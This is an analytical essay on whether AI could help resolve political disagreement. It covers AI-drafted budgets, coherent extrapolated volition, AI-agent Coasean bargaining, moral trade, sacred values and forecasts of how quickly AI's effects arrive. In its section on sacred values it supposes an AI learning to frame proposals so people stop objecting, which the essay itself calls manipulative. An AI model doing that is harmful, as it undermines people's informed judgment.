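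From 1988, Congress therefore relied on independent commissions. Under the system it adopted in 1990, the Pentagon drew up a list using published criteria, and a commission held hearings and revised the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to block them all. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations, and Congress never blocked a list. In 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking that year's list.

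The commissions are good evidence that this method can overcome competing interests. They are weaker evidence that it would work for Plato, because nearly everyone accepted that the army had too many bases, whereas members of Congress disagree about what a budget is for. Some members would reject Plato's entire budget if it funded abortions, and others might if it didn't. The method suits competing interests better than the competing values that Brands blames for most deadlocks.

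The base closures also had the advantage of taking effect if Congress did nothing, whereas a budget needs a majority to vote for it. Congress could give Plato's budget the same advantage by law, though it has been reluctant to give up that much control. In 2010, it created a board whose proposed savings in Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, would take effect unless Congress replaced or blocked them. Costs grew slowly enough that the board never had to act, no president filled its seats, and Congress abolished it in 2018. Congress has also refused several Pentagon requests for another round of base closures.

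An all-or-nothing vote gives great power to whoever writes the proposal, as the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978. Suppose most legislators want to spend $50 billion on a programme that will get nothing if they reject the budget. If they dislike overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, they will accept any figure up to $100 billion. If Plato wrote the proposal, its instructions would determine where in that range the figure fell.

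Someone must tell Plato how to weigh a few farmers who care intensely about a subsidy against millions of taxpayers who mildly dislike it. Plato might be immune to donations, as Brands says, but donations could still sway the people who instruct it. Interest groups could also pay for thousands of articles and messages to make their demands look popular. The base closures suggest that publishing the criteria before anyone knows who will lose would be a partial safeguard. Lobbyists have less reason to fight over a rule when they can't tell whether it will help or hurt their clients.

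The choice of model matters too. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that many worries about AI are really about who controls it. They point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built as a public good. Congress could ask several models, including a public one, to draft budgets from the same published instructions to see how much the results differ.

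Voters may object even to a good budget if an AI appears to have decided it. In a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people consistently judged decisions about the European Union's budget to be illegitimate when AI alone made them. They saw decisions as more legitimate when AI assisted human politicians. Brands's plan falls between the two, since legislators would vote but could not change anything. It would probably seem more legitimate if they could send the budget back once with objections, as the president could with the list of bases.

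### What governments have handed over

Albania has come closest to giving an AI public office. In September 2025, it named a chatbot called Diella minister for public procurement, and Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would help to curb corruption, according to 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds*. The chatbot's stated role was to assist people, not replace them, and Rama kept formal responsibility for it, so the title of minister exaggerates its power. Even an AI that takes no bribes does little to prevent corruption if the people who run it are corrupt, and a few months after the appointment, Albanian prosecutors were investigating the leaders of the state agency that had developed Diella over suspected rigging of tenders.

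Most governments have been more cautious. The OECD reviewed 200 government uses of AI, and the largest share involved designing and delivering public services. France, for example, uses AI to help officials draft replies to the public, but the officials make the final decision. In *AI-Driven Decision Support for Public Budgeting*, Dhungel, Watermann and colleagues explored how AI could help German states and towns prepare their budgets, a task in which officials struggle with too much information. No national legislature appears to have committed itself to accepting or rejecting an AI's budget without changes.

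Courts have made the same distinction between advice and decisions. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but did not let its score determine a sentence. As Rost notes, this rule works because a judge can still form her own view of the case. If an AI became much better than judges at such predictions, a judge might stop disagreeing with it, and the AI would in effect decide the sentence even though the law hadn't changed.

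Officials can hand over decisions in this way without any public debate. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a crude automated calculation rather than advanced AI, the government wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 welfare recipients before abandoning the method in 2019. Many recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. Governments that use AI for advice could watch for a similar handover by recording how often officials overrule the AI and how often they were right to do so.

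## Could shared reflection or bargaining overcome a conflict of values?

Suppose an advanced AI had settled every factual question about a carbon tax, and people believed its answers. Voters might still disagree about how much people today owe to future generations. Premise 3 would be true of the tax, because more information could not resolve that disagreement. But voters might still adopt the tax if longer reflection changed their values, or if its supporters offered its opponents something in return for their support.

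### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) was hopeful about reflection. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, rather than on what they ask for today. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but leave him disappointed, so in a sense he wants box B.

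Yudkowsky extends this idea from facts to values. He defines humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had together become more like the people we hope to be. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. An AI guided by this definition would not count the murder among Fred's wishes.

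The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agreed. It would consider how strong a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a mild, confused one among 60 per cent. It would need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Where people's wishes diverged, it would keep the options open so that they could decide later.

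The proposal therefore allows for lasting disagreement. If wiser and better-informed people would still disagree about abortion, the AI would not choose a side, and the deadlock would continue. The proposal would help most with disputes that exist only because people haven't thought about them long enough, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

People would also have trouble checking the AI's conclusions. It might tell a voter that she would support the carbon tax after a thousand years of thought, but unless it could take her through the reasoning, she would have to trust it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes when Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He would let an AI look further ahead, but mainly to warn people against things they would regret. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*,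 he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and one of its main problems is that human values may not converge.

### Why wiser people might still disagree

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that most people probably would not converge on the right values and act on them, even under good conditions. They accept that many moral disputes are really about facts, and that AI could greatly increase people's capacity to reflect. But they think today's agreement makes people's values look closer than they are.

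People with very different values agree about health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants would both welcome a cure for malaria. But with much more powerful technology, the first might want to give people lives of constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever direction each takes, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

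Social pressure can also make people's values look more alike. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that members should give up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. This gives some reason for hope, because it shows that a belief people adopt under pressure can become sincere. But pressure makes people agree with whoever is strongest, who may be wrong.

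People may also refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach after more reflection. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that, after endless ethical reflection, he would no longer see why his partner should matter more than a stranger, but he will probably buy the present anyway. Others will choose AI advisers that share their religion or politics, as most people did when researchers offered them a choice of partisan fact-checking chatbots. They will ask these advisers how to advance their views rather than whether to change them.

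Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument covers both moral realism and *antirealism*, the view that no moral truths exist independently of what people think. If realism is true, reflection could lead everyone to the same answer, but they expect most people to find that answer strange or even alien. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people to act on it, many will avoid learning it, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, many will accept the truth and act as they did before.

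If antirealism is true, there is no single answer for people to reach through reflection. They start from different intuitions and find different arguments persuasive, so they can reach very different conclusions without making any mistakes. Even two people who want to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences are best.

The argument about moral realism relies on a guess that people would find the moral truth unwelcome. People have accepted some very strange truths in physics, although accepting those didn't require them to give money away, as accepting a moral truth might. The argument about antirealism is harder to answer, because shared biology gives people similar starting points but may not keep their values similar if they reflect for centuries or use technology to change their own nature.

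### Agreeing on the next step

However, Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very high standard. They ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, which in their view depends on difficult questions such as what kinds of digital minds to create. A country deciding whether to adopt a malaria vaccine doesn't need to answer those questions.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two moral views, each with a prioritized list of improvements to the world. Both lists might begin with curing the most easily cured diseases and then ending extreme poverty. They say the lists would eventually diverge, but that the point of divergence could be very far from the world today. People could therefore agree on many of the remedies an AI might propose in the coming decades, even if they would never agree on the best possible future.

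However, people who want the same improvement can still reject a particular remedy, as opponents of Golden Rice did. Some disputes also arise long before the easy improvements run out. People already disagree about abortion, for example, and will still disagree about it even if they cure malaria together.

### Paying opponents to accept a remedy

People who can't agree may still make a deal. Suppose a remedy is worth 100 to its supporters and would be a loss of 60 to its opponents, in units that both sides would accept as payment. If the opponents can block it, the supporters can offer them any amount between 60 and 100, and both sides will gain. With a payment of 80, each side gains 20. The opponents don't have to change their minds, and their loss can even include moral objections, provided there is something they would accept in return.

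The remedy would also go ahead if the supporters had the right to impose it, because the opponents would pay at most 60 to stop it and the supporters would want at least 100 to give it up. This illustrates the *Coase theorem*, which the economist Ronald Coase set out in 1960. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the arrangement that creates the most total value, whoever holds the right at the start. The starting rights determine only who pays whom. Coase knew that bargaining always has costs, and he wanted economists to study these transaction costs more.

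Governments already make deals of this kind. In 2020, Germany passed laws to end coal power by 2038, with up to €40 billion for coal regions and €4.35 billion for the companies running its lignite (brown coal) power stations. The conflict was mostly over interests rather than values, and the government could negotiate with a small number of companies and states.

Bargaining gets much harder with more parties. Suppose ten parties can each veto a remedy that is worth 100 to its supporters. Each would lose 6 from it but demands 15. The supporters would have to pay 150, so they give up, although everyone could have gained. Each party has a reason to demand too much, because if the other nine settle for 6 each, or 54 in total, the last one can demand almost all of the remaining 46.

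The supporters may also fail to raise the money, because each would rather let the others pay. In 2007, Ecuador offered not to extract the oil under part of Yasuní national park if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was worth. By 2013 only about $13 million had arrived, and the president abandoned the plan. In 2023, 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling there, even though other countries had never paid the sum Ecuador asked for.

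### An AI negotiator for every citizen

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that AI could make such bargains easy enough for everyday use. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents in a moment.

In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, so their agent sets a high price for diesel lorries to use their street. A delivery company's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and either pays the family and their neighbours or sends the lorry another way. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear her route. A simple ban on traffic would treat her journey the same as a delivery of garden furniture.

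Krier also thinks agents could help people who are too scattered to organise. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition and name a single price. He would have people settle matters such as the character of a neighbourhood by voting, with one vote each, rather than leave everything to the highest bidder. The state would still enforce contracts, protect basic rights and prohibit catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, which he says nobody should be able to buy permission to create.

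Researchers have only begun to test how well AI agents make agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a bargaining task for self-interested agents that can write and carry out their own contracts. It notes that economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which such agents would drastically reduce transaction costs.

Lower transaction costs would not solve every collective action problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers giving each worker an AI agent to negotiate with an employer that wants to automate. The worker and employer could reach a deal that suited them both, but it would ignore the harm that the employer's automation does to other firms. All the firms could instead negotiate a joint limit on automation, but each would do better by leaving the agreement, even if negotiating it had cost nothing.

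### When nobody knows what the others would accept

Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with people who hold out for absurd prices. If a developer wants to build near ten homes, each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the numbers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Every owner then receives the same amount. Krier argues that owners do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating doesn't increase anyone's payment and could make the deal fail.

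This works only if no owner's number affects the common price. Even then, the club can fail when everyone is honest. Suppose nine owners would each lose 5 and the tenth would lose 15. To satisfy all ten with equal payments, the developer would have to pay each owner 15, or 150 in total, for a project worth 100. Paying each owner only what they would lose would cost 60, but it would give every owner a reason to exaggerate.

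The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone has a veto and nobody knows what the others would accept, the chance of agreeing on a project can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if everyone knows the project is worthwhile. Faster negotiation doesn't help, because people still benefit from hiding what they want.

An AI that could tell what each person would really accept would help, but people would have good reason to keep their data from it. Krier himself wants users to have complete privacy and control over the profiles their agents build, which would protect them from manipulation and also preserve their ability to bluff.

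Krier suggests two further measures against hold-outs. Owners could pay a regular tax on the price they claim, so that someone who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 a year at a rate of 1 per cent. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also punish a widow who sincerely would not accept $10 million to see her street change. He would also make those who block a project compensate the people who would have gained from it. In the original example, the opponents would have to pay 100 to avoid losing 60, so they would give in. This solves the problem by removing their right to refuse for free, which a legislature would first have to approve.

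### Trading one moral cause for another

Besides offering money, people can make moral trades. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it, although neither has persuaded the other.

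People can trade even when they hold opposite views. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the two donations would cancel out, both can agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each believes their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca would then think the two donations together were worth $500 to her campaign, so she should prefer giving the $2,000 to Oxfam if she values a dollar there at more than 25 cents for her campaign.

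This trade saves money but leaves the gun bill undecided. To get a remedy adopted, people usually have to trade over policies, as parties in a legislature do. Suppose two parties can each block any new law, and they score two proposals like this:

| | Carbon tax | Ban on factory farms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate party | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| Animal welfare party | −4 | +9 | +5 |

Two parties can each have a proposal that would fail alone, but both gain if the proposals pass together. Stockholm's congestion charge began with a similar deal between the Greens and the Social Democrats. An AI could search thousands of proposals for such combinations, including deals among so many parties that no human negotiator would think of them.

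Such deals can harm people outside them. In 1930, members of the US Congress traded votes to protect one another's local industries and passed the Smoot–Hawley tariff, which raised prices for consumers and provoked other countries to retaliate. Ord acknowledges that a moral trade can also make things worse by the standards of people outside it, though he thinks this would seldom outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part.

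Moral trade also works less well between people who care intensely about the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both value worship above all but follow different gods. Either of them could make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights are in a similar position. They could redirect some of the money they spend campaigning against each other, but many would not give way on the law itself in return for a concession on another issue.

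Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. An AI could check receipts and might make a reasonable guess about what Paul would otherwise have done, but even Paul may not know.

During the 2000 US presidential election, websites let supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader in different states swap votes, so that Gore would get votes in states where they might change the result. Some of these sites closed because their owners feared prosecution, although a court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 over whether the law allowed them. Software for these trades already existed,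 so uncertainty about the law was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of finding a partner.

### Promises that a government can break

A deal over policy often lasts for decades, and either side can back out, so neither can safely go first. Suppose a carbon tax closes a mine and costs the miners 3 a year for twenty years, or 60 in total. The government promises them 4 a year. If a new government stops the payments after five years, the miners will have received only 20. Paying them the full 80 at the start would protect them, but they could then vote for a party that promised to repeal the tax and reopen the mine.

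The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in his 2003 paper "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" that courts can enforce a contract between two companies, but no higher authority can make a state keep its promises. A ruler who blocks a reform because he might lose his position could in theory accept a pension to step aside, but he won't trust the offer because his successors would control the money. The public can't safely pay him to stay on and allow the reform either, since he could take the money and still block it.

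Better ways of making promises seem to help. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when players had more opportunities to make commitments, even when only some players had them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI could enable ironclad contracts. But a contract that no later government could break would also bind people who never agreed to it and who might have good reasons to change the policy.

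Krier accepts Acemoglu's point and replies that openly recorded deals would make cheating politically damaging for a government. He also wants AI to audit public spending and look for signs of corruption. This should help most against theft and secret favours. It would help the miners less, because a government that stops their payments may do so openly and with most voters' support.

### Unequal bidders and unequal rights

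The outcome of bargaining depends on what people can pay, which reflects their wealth as well as how much they care. Suppose a factory would gain $100 by polluting the air of ten poor villagers. If the villagers have a right to clean air and each would want at least $12 to give it up, the factory would have to pay at least $120, so the air stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the villagers would have to pay it to stop. They can afford only $3 each, or $30 in total, so the factory pollutes. The starting rights therefore determine whether the factory pollutes as well as who pays, contrary to the simple version of the Coase theorem.

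Krier acknowledges this problem and adds that people generally demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. He suggests that governments give everyone a basic agent, much as they provide public defenders, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. A reader of his essay on the Cosmos Institute's website worries that the rich will still have better agents. Even if everyone's agents were equally good, the rich could still bid more. Krier's suggestion of equal votes on community matters avoids this, but voting again lets majorities overrule minorities and, with more than two options, runs into the difficulties Arrow's theorem describes.

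He would start from the rights existing law provides and leave changes to democratic politics. That is practical, but existing rights can be deeply unjust. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, the law treated enslaved people as their owners' property, so Parliament paid the owners £20 million, around 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several more years. The payment helped overcome the owners' opposition, but a fair bargain would have compensated the people they had enslaved.

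Value disagreements are often about who should have the right in the first place. Someone who thinks future generations are entitled to a stable climate will not accept that today's polluters should be paid to leave it alone. The two sides would have to settle who has the right, or agree to set that question aside, before their agents could negotiate.

### Things people refuse to price

Some people are offended by the idea of a payment. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied *sacred values*, which people consider too important for anyone to weigh against money. In one experiment, students from political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and sales of things such as human organs, votes and the right to adopt orphans. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average outrage was 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the others.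 Only the libertarians showed almost no outrage, but there were just 12 of them.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy named Johnny or use the money for other hospital needs. Their average outrage depended on how long he took to decide as well as on what he chose:

| | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
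|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |

People condemned the director for even considering the money seriously. When he had only one liver and had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him if he took his time. The participants were students judging imaginary decisions, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. An AI that carefully calculated how much money would persuade people to give up a sacred value might anger them more than one that never raised the subject.

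In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published surveys of Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among people who treated the disputed issues as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. Opposition fell when the deal included a painful symbolic concession by the other side, such as giving up a claim it considered sacred. *What Sustains Wars* likewise warns that trying to buy off devoted fighters could backfire.

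But people compromise on sacred values more often than they admit. Tetlock (2003) reports that they frequently accept trade-offs involving these values when someone presents them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Governments put a price on life whenever they decide how much to spend on road safety, and few voters complain. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos against particular weapons also restrain people less when they conflict with other norms. An AI might learn to present its proposals in whatever way made people stop objecting, which would help if their objections came from confusion but would otherwise be manipulative.

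Trading concessions may work better than offering cash. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022 about possible peace deals. The deals covered eight issues, including settlements, Jerusalem, prisoners and water. Each issue could either stay as it was or change in a specified way, giving 256 combinations. Each person ranked eight deals and then placed the existing situation among them. From these rankings, the researchers estimated how much each population valued each change, and found that both preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the existing situation. The most popular deals included practical changes that would improve daily life.

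This is encouraging evidence that agreement is possible even in a bitter conflict, and an AI could carry out similar surveys in much more detail. But the estimates describe the average member of each population, and people with stronger views may be able to block a deal. In 2009, the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad told Atran and a colleague that he would never accept a state of Israel. The survey also predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza. Cavatorta and colleagues found that Israelis exposed to violence were less open to compromise, so some of the 55 deals may no longer be acceptable to both sides.

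Krier would use law and equal voting to keep some matters out of the market. That would prevent an auction of votes or orphans, but people also disagree about which matters to exclude. The libertarians in Tetlock's experiment, for example, would have excluded very little.

### Threats

Easier bargaining could also help people profit from threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. If he pays, he loses money he could have spent on something worthwhile, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would have been better off if Alice couldn't bargain with him. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, but they think that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of moral trade.

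Generous offers can have a similar effect without anyone making an explicit threat. Ord notes that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. Something like this happened under a UN scheme that let factories, mostly in China and India, earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they created as a by-product. Some factories appear to have produced more of the gas to be paid for destroying it. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they saw that they did more harm than good. The European Union did stop accepting these credits in 2013, but only after the factories had earned large profits.

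Within a country, laws against blackmail and extortion can prevent many threats, and Krier's proposal relies on a state to enforce such laws. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, since some groups would expect to gain from making threats. No such system exists between countries. A government that could afford solar geoengineering might threaten to begin unless its neighbours paid, and the neighbours' AI agents could do little more than negotiate the amount.

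## How much delay should a forecast of AI's effects allow for disagreement?

Bargaining and reflection take time even when they succeed, so a forecast of what advanced AI will achieve depends partly on how long people spend arguing. Suppose a remedy now needs ten years of research, five years of approval and political agreement, and five years of rollout. AI might speed up the research without affecting the rest:

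| | Research | Approval and agreement | Rollout | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Research ten times faster | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Instant research | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Research ten times faster, later stages twice as fast | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

Making research ten times faster saves nine years. Making it instant saves only one more, whereas halving the two later stages saves another five.

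Disagreement causes only part of the delay in those later stages. If trials take three of the five years in the middle and political argument takes two, the argument accounts for a tenth of the total today (2 of 20 years). Once research is ten times faster, the argument still takes two years but accounts for nearly a fifth of the total (2 of 11 years).

An AI could also work on hundreds of remedies at once. The world might wait 11 years for the first and then get many more every year, if the later stages could handle the numbers. If a regulator can judge 50 drugs a year and AI raises applications from 50 to 500 a year, 450 drugs will be waiting after one year, which is nine years' work. Legislatures have a similar problem, since every disputed bill takes debating time from other bills.

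### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what holds back progress once intelligence is plentiful, much as an air force with enough pilots may run short of planes. He lists five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster because a cleverer scientist is watching them.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
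- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

Disagreement belongs to the fourth limit. Amodei thinks that regulations or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. But he expects AI to find ways round many such constraints over time. It might improve the clinical trial system, help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy, or develop laboratory models good enough to replace some human trials.

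His timetable starts when AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He predicts that biology would then make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that clinical trials would not prevent this, because much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work, and a large benefit can be shown quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough.

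Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in the same 5 to 10 years. He doesn't say how much of the other half would be held up by disagreement. He also mentions other obstacles, including corruption, weak institutions and patients' suspicion of treatments that work.

Amodei is less confident about economic growth, because it depends more on people. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He puts income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a head. Ten years of 20 per cent growth would raise that to about $12,400, ignoring population growth. If governments rejected the AI's economic advice and got only the 10 per cent from technology, it would reach about $5,200. On these numbers, rejecting the advice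 could cost these countries more than half of the income they might have had.

### Cowen's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that human imperfections and existing institutional and legal constraints limit progress more than Amodei thinks.

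Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate at which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them would become the limit. Inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government, also tend to take up a growing share of the economy as the efficient ones improve, and he expects these sectors, including universities, to be slow to use AI. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which after twenty years would make the economy about 10 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

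Cowen also argues that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter more, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). The table above shows the same effect. Approval and agreement take five years whether research takes ten years or none, so faster research makes them a larger share of the total delay without making them take longer. If AI also helped regulators check applications, approval and agreement could take less time and still be the largest part of the remaining delay.

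Several of Cowen's obstacles, such as energy shortages, have nothing to do with disagreement. An overworked regulator can also delay a drug that everybody wants.

### The dispute over "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish the invention of an AI method from its development into a product, its adoption by an individual or firm, and its spread through society. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the other stages much.

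Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. This delay could happen without a dispute about values, because the owners wanted higher output but had to learn how to get it.

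Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also think societies will not, and should not, let AI run experiments on people as fast as it can design the experiments.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy an official AI system, but the doctors and legal professionals in two studies mostly didn't wait for their institutions to decide. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and the other found that the share of legal professionals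 using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting.

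Both sides mostly discuss how fast people will use AI, rather than how fast they will adopt the remedies it proposes. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient tonight, but she can't prescribe a new drug until a regulator approves it. AI companies can use their own models for research without asking the public, so disagreement may slow the adoption of remedies far more than their invention.

The AI Futures Project addresses adoption by suggesting that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That could work well for duplicated forms and slow filing systems, but some red tape exists because people wanted it. An AI could quickly draft simpler rules for nuclear power, but opponents of nuclear power would still object to them.

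Kapoor and colleagues returned to the problem in November 2026, when they announced a non-profit organisation to study what stands between AI's abilities and its effects on society. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. In their example, the first group says AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. The second replies that clinical trials take years, which is true but often ends the conversation. Kapoor and colleagues would continue it by asking whether computer simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently.

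They cite Amodei's essay as an example of the first view, which seems a little unfair, since he lists the same obstacles and also wants to reform clinical trials. They and Amodei now differ largely over how quickly reform would come. Reform can also require agreement. A dying patient and a healthy one may disagree about how much evidence a drug should need, and speeding up approval means settling on some level of risk.

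### What surveys and models estimate

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and the public how AI would affect the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, the survey included 69 economists and ended in February 2026.

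The median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year around 2050, and only 3.5 per cent if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance. They answered before most of this year's advances, so that estimate may be out of date, but the 3.5 per cent forecast doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is.

The economists most often cited slow and uneven spread to explain why such powerful technology would add so little. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Disagreement about what AI would be able to do accounted for only 5.2 per cent of the variance in forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The rest came from different views about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI.

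The survey also gives some indication of how much political delay economists expect. About 72 per cent of them wanted the government to pay for retraining workers displaced by automation, as did most people in every other group. Yet the economists gave the policy only about a 10 per cent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. The low figure partly reflects the short deadline, given the ordinary pace of Congress. Many respondents expected rapid AI progress to make such policies more likely in the long run.

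Growth is slow in economic models for a different reason. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes production as a chain whose weak links, the tasks AI cannot do, limit total output. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all mental work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 per cent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

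The results depend heavily on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that a related model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests output will be about 4 per cent higher by 2040. In the model's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent. These models would predict delays even if everyone agreed, so they can't show how much delay disagreement causes.

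*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) cites an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 had slowed American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. Over thirty years, that would leave the economy about a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been. The estimate is a poor measure of what disagreement costs, because it includes rules that hardly anyone disputes and because growth statistics leave out many of the benefits of regulation, such as cleaner air. But it does suggest that small delays across a whole economy can add up.

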